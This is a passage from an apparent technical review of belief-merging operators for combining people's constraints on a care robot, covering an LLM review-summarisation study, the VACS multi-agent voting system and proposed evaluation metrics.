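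Each question can still be hard, because no known method solves satisfiability quickly in every case. Solvers are often much faster than the worst case, but only if the constraints are available as logical conditions. A constraint stored in a neural network would first have to be translated into such conditions or approximated by them.

Quota operators also let the program write the merged set as a single formula and reuse it every night. The formula in the paper lists every group of k people and requires at least one group's constraints to hold. Among 100 people, a quota of three gives 161,700 groups. A quota of 50 gives about 10²⁹, which is too many to list, so a program would have to count supporters instead.

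Complexity also can't be relied on to prevent manipulation. Everaere and colleagues show that deciding whether a person can manipulate sum is in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains very hard problems. But this is only an upper limit on the difficulty, and a person planning a night check has few options to try.

There is much less evidence about actual running times. In 2011, Konieczny and Pino Pérez could list only a handful of implementations and found no comparison of their speed.

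### Merging opinions before a language model writes them up

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) tests whether merging helps language models summarise film reviews without hiding disagreement. The test set had 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. One model read each review and marked seven aspects, including plot, script and pacing, as positive or negative. A program merged the marks using summed distances, and another model turned the result into a paragraph.

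The study compared this with two methods that leave the language model to combine the reviews. One gives it all the reviews and tells it to combine them, and the other has it answer questions about them first. A separate model, GPT-4.1, graded the summaries out of ten. The table shows how clearly the summaries from the four open-weight models tested expressed disagreement, according to those grades.

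| Model | Fuse all reviews | Answer questions first | Merge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 3 billion parameters | 1.18 | 1.95 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA, 8 billion | 3.25 | 2.13 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.68 | 2.78 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 6.36 | 2.66 | 6.71 |

When merging came first, scores were similar whichever model wrote the text. But compared with fusing, merging helped mainly the LLaMA models, and some of their low fusion scores had little to do with disagreement. For the paper's sample film, both LLaMA models answered the fusion prompt with programming instructions instead of a summary. Seven short statements are also much easier to summarise than 94 reviews, regardless of how a program produces them.

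The merging step itself was very simple. The study used no fixed requirement linking the aspects, so the total distance splits into a separate sum for each one:

D(w) = Σ over aspects j of (the number of critics who disagree with w about j)

When every mark is either positive or negative, minimising this total is the same as taking a majority vote on each aspect. If 60 critics like the plot and 34 don't, the merged result is "positive", just as it would be if all 94 had liked it. Only a tie produces a mixed result. The study therefore provides good evidence for separating the decision from the writing, but little evidence on whether belief merging handles conflicts better than voting.

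### A panel of agents with formal constraints

*VACS* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) combines the answers of four AI agents, each prompted to emphasise rigour, efficiency, safety or general competence. The system estimates how much weight each agent gives to five qualities, such as completeness and safety, and writes the important ones as formal rules. A checker tests each step of an agent's reasoning against these rules. If a step breaks a rule, the system looks for a replacement that passes, and abstains if it finds none. The system then settles disagreements with a weighted vote that accounts for how well any subgroup of agents could do alone.

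| Method | Mathematics (200 tasks) | Medical questions (over 1,200) | Cybersecurity incidents (500) | Logically inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.5% | 78.0% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Informed voting | 93.5% | 81.8% | 72.0% | 25.0% |
| Rule checking only | 94.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 7.8% |
| VACS | 95.0% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 0.0% |

In the paper's table, the largest gain over the best alternative was 8 percentage points, on cybersecurity. (The paper's text gives this gain as 3.) In mathematics, removing the rule checker left accuracy at 95.0% but raised the inconsistency rate to 14.7%. Replacing the weighted vote with a majority vote reduced accuracy to 90.5%.

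The system applies a quality's rule only when that quality has enough weight, and its performance was sensitive to this threshold. In a separate mathematics test, accuracy fell from 82% to 56% when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5. They describe the higher setting as too strict, but under their formula a higher threshold removes rules. Before using a system like this, a designer would want to know whether accuracy fell because the setting was too strict or because it removed rules.

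Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test of value inference is partly circular, because it recovers differences they had put into the prompts. They call the system a proof of concept. Their results also don't include how often the system abstained, which matters a great deal for a robot that has to check on a patient.

Neither study merged prohibitions learned from people's behaviour, compared sum with leximax or a quota, or tested what happens when each person's constraints are reasonable but μ makes them impossible to satisfy together. The questions also had a reference answer or summary to compare with, which doesn't exist when residents disagree about being filmed.

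### What to measure

A designer can still report how a merged set treats the people it came from. The next table does this for the five-person case. It counts each person's set as three requirements, one for each method, and assumes that the robot picks at random from the actions it is allowed to take.

| Operator | Behaviours permitted, out of seven | Requirements broken: each of the three, each of the two | Largest distance for anyone | Share of the result that a left-out person accepts |
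|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0%, 100% | 3 | 9% |
| Leximax | 2 | 33%, 67% | 2 | 0% |
| Sum with drastic distance | 1 | 0%, 100% | 3 | 30% |
| Quota of two | 2 | 50%, 50% | 3 | 30% |

The size of the permitted set shows whether the robot has room to act, but it should be reported with a list of tasks the robot can still complete. Two permitted behaviours that both check on the patient are more useful than a million that all leave the robot in the corridor.

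The designer should report the percentage of broken requirements for each person, because an average would hide the main difference between sum and leximax. Under sum, the average is 40%, but all the broken requirements belong to two of the five people. Under leximax, the average is slightly higher, at about 47%, and all five people have some requirements broken. These percentages depend on how the designer divides each set into requirements, so it also helps to report how many people have at least one broken.

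Comparing merged sets by the worst-off person's distance favours leximax, but that distance is of little use if breaking one requirement already does all the harm. In that case, the designer should describe what the robot would do to that person instead of reporting the distance.

The last column shows how much of the merged result each person accepts when they are left out of the merge, averaged over all five people. For sum, each of the three accepts one of the seven tied behaviours, and neither of the two accepts anything in the result, so the average is (3 × 1/7 + 0)/5, or about 9%. This is a sensible test for witnesses, because a result that captures their shared standard should also suit a witness who was left out. For people with claims of their own, it mostly measures how typical each person is.

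With real demonstrators, the designer doesn't know everything that a person left out of the merge accepts, and has to rely on what that person did. The designer can measure how often the merged set forbids something the person did, and how often it permits something they refused despite a good reason to do it. Neither measurement is much use alone, because a set can score perfectly on the first by permitting everything and on the second by forbidding everything.

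The designer can also hold back some of each person's nights and check whether the person breaks the constraints the robot inferred from the other nights. The nights held back should include unusual ones, such as nights when the phone line was down.
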